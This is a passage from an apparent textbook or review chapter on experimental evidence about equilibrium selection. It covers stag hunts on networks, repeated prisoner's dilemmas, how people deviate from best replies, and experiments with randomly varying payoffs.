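Players on the lattice hunted hare significantly more often than those on the larger circle, even though both groups had the same instructions and did not know how they were arranged. According to the theory, stag and hare hunters can coexist in stable patterns on a lattice, but none of the eight populations settled into one.

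Other experiments find weaker effects of network structure. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a network of tight clusters with a random one. Simulations had predicted more coordination on the better equilibrium in the clustered network, but people reached it no more often there than in the random one. Participants did not follow a pure best-reply rule, and when the simulations used the rule they did follow, the results matched the experiment. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Inexperienced groups sometimes reached it too, and network structure did not affect how often.

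### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In theory, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium when δ is above one threshold and risk-dominant when δ is above a second, higher threshold. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* tests these predictions by having people play many repeated games, so that they can learn. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined with experience to low levels, as it does in one-shot dilemmas.

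The higher threshold matters more for whether cooperation becomes common. Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled experiments from 15 papers, and Dal Bó and colleagues summarise the results. When always defecting is risk-dominant against the grim strategy, few people cooperate in the first round, and the tipping share makes little difference. When grim is risk-dominant, cooperation increases as the tipping share falls. With our usual payoffs, we therefore expect little cooperation when δ is below 0.6, even between 0.5 and 0.6, where cooperation is an equilibrium. We expect somewhat more just above 0.6, and a lot at 0.9, where the tipping share is only 6%.

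In the 16 simultaneous stag hunts, too, the rate of stag hunting is low and fairly flat when hare is risk-dominant and rises steeply when stag is. But in stag hunts that people play one at a time, stag often does well even when hare is risk-dominant.

The tipping share helps explain cooperation even in games with a known last round, where standard theory predicts none. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran a new one. They found that initial cooperation depends strongly on the payoffs and the length of the game, and that the size of always defect's basin of attraction explains an important part of this dependence.

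### How people deviate from best replies

The predictions of models with rare mutations depend on how often people deviate from their usual rule, and on which deviations are more common. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, measured both in a coordination game on networks. About 96% of decisions were best replies to what others had just done. Deviations were less frequent when they reduced the player's payoff more, as in logit choice and in van Damme and Weibull's model, where avoiding mistakes takes effort. Some people also deviated more than others.

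Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran 12 sessions in which 20 people played for 200 rounds. Everyone benefited from choosing the same action as the others, but one group preferred that everyone choose *a* and the other that everyone choose *b*. More than 92% of decisions were best replies. People deviated less often over time, and how often they deviated depended on the payoff from the best reply but not on the payoff from the deviation.

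These two results are more similar than they seem. In Lim and Neary's game, as more people choose the popular action, its payoff rises and the other action's payoff falls. When the best reply has a high payoff, a player who deviates from it therefore usually loses a lot, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the payoff or to the potential loss.

Lim and Neary's clearest finding is that people deviated towards the outcome their own group preferred. In the first of three games, when *a* was the best reply for everyone, people who preferred *a* deviated about 2% of the time and people who preferred *b* about 21% of the time. Many deviations were also deliberate. People who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% for everyone else, and some players said afterwards that they had deviated to signal unhappiness with the current outcome. Mäs and Nax found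 little repeated deviation of this kind, perhaps because their players did not know each other's payoffs and had less reason to signal.

This supports Bergin and Lipman's argument that people who are doing well have less reason to experiment. If players in a stag hunt behaved this way, hare hunters would try stag more often than stag hunters try hare, and all-stag would last longer than it does when all mistakes are equally likely. All-stag still might not last longer than all-hare, because in a big population that would require a very large difference between the two rates.

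Deliberate deviations probably also make change faster. In the first game, leaving the equilibrium in which all 20 people choose *b* takes nine deviations, and leaving the one in which they all choose *a* takes seven. If each person deviated independently at the average rate of 10.8%, nine or more would do so in the same round about once in 9,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 270. Yet in every session, the population moved from one basin of attraction to another at least five times in 200 rounds. Some of these moves needed only three deviations, because they started from another equilibrium, in which each group chose its own favourite. But to leave that equilibrium repeatedly, the population had to keep returning to it, and each return meant leaving the basin of one of the other equilibria.

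### When payoffs are random

Payoffs stayed fixed in all these experiments, so they test the theory of equilibrium selection but not the theory of volatility. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, come closer to testing volatility by drawing the payoffs of each game at random. People coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower distribution. Frydman and Nunnari attribute this to limits on how precisely people can process payoffs, and estimate that this imprecision accounts for nearly half the variability in behaviour.

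This suggests that more variable payoffs can make coordination harder. But two people who both hunt hare have coordinated without cooperating, so coordination isn't the same as cooperation. And the effect comes from how people perceive payoffs, whereas in the biological models volatility matters because growth compounds.

Vesely and Wengström's experiment is more directly about cooperation. They found that risk kept cooperation from declining, but they found little evidence that people were cooperating to share the risk, which is the reason models of pooling would suggest.

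These experiments therefore leave most of the volatility theory untested. A test of the half-variance penalty would need payoffs that compound from round to round and strategies that spread in proportion to their growth. A test of Burdzy and colleagues' contagion would need payoffs that drift far enough to make each action dominant at times, and players who can change their action only occasionally.

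The effect of a varying temptation should be easier to test. In our repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.65, grim is risk-dominant when the temptation is always 5. If players see the temptation vary between 4 and 6, grim is not risk-dominant in games that start with a 6. First-round cooperation should be lower in those games than in games with a constant temptation, even though the average payoffs are the same.
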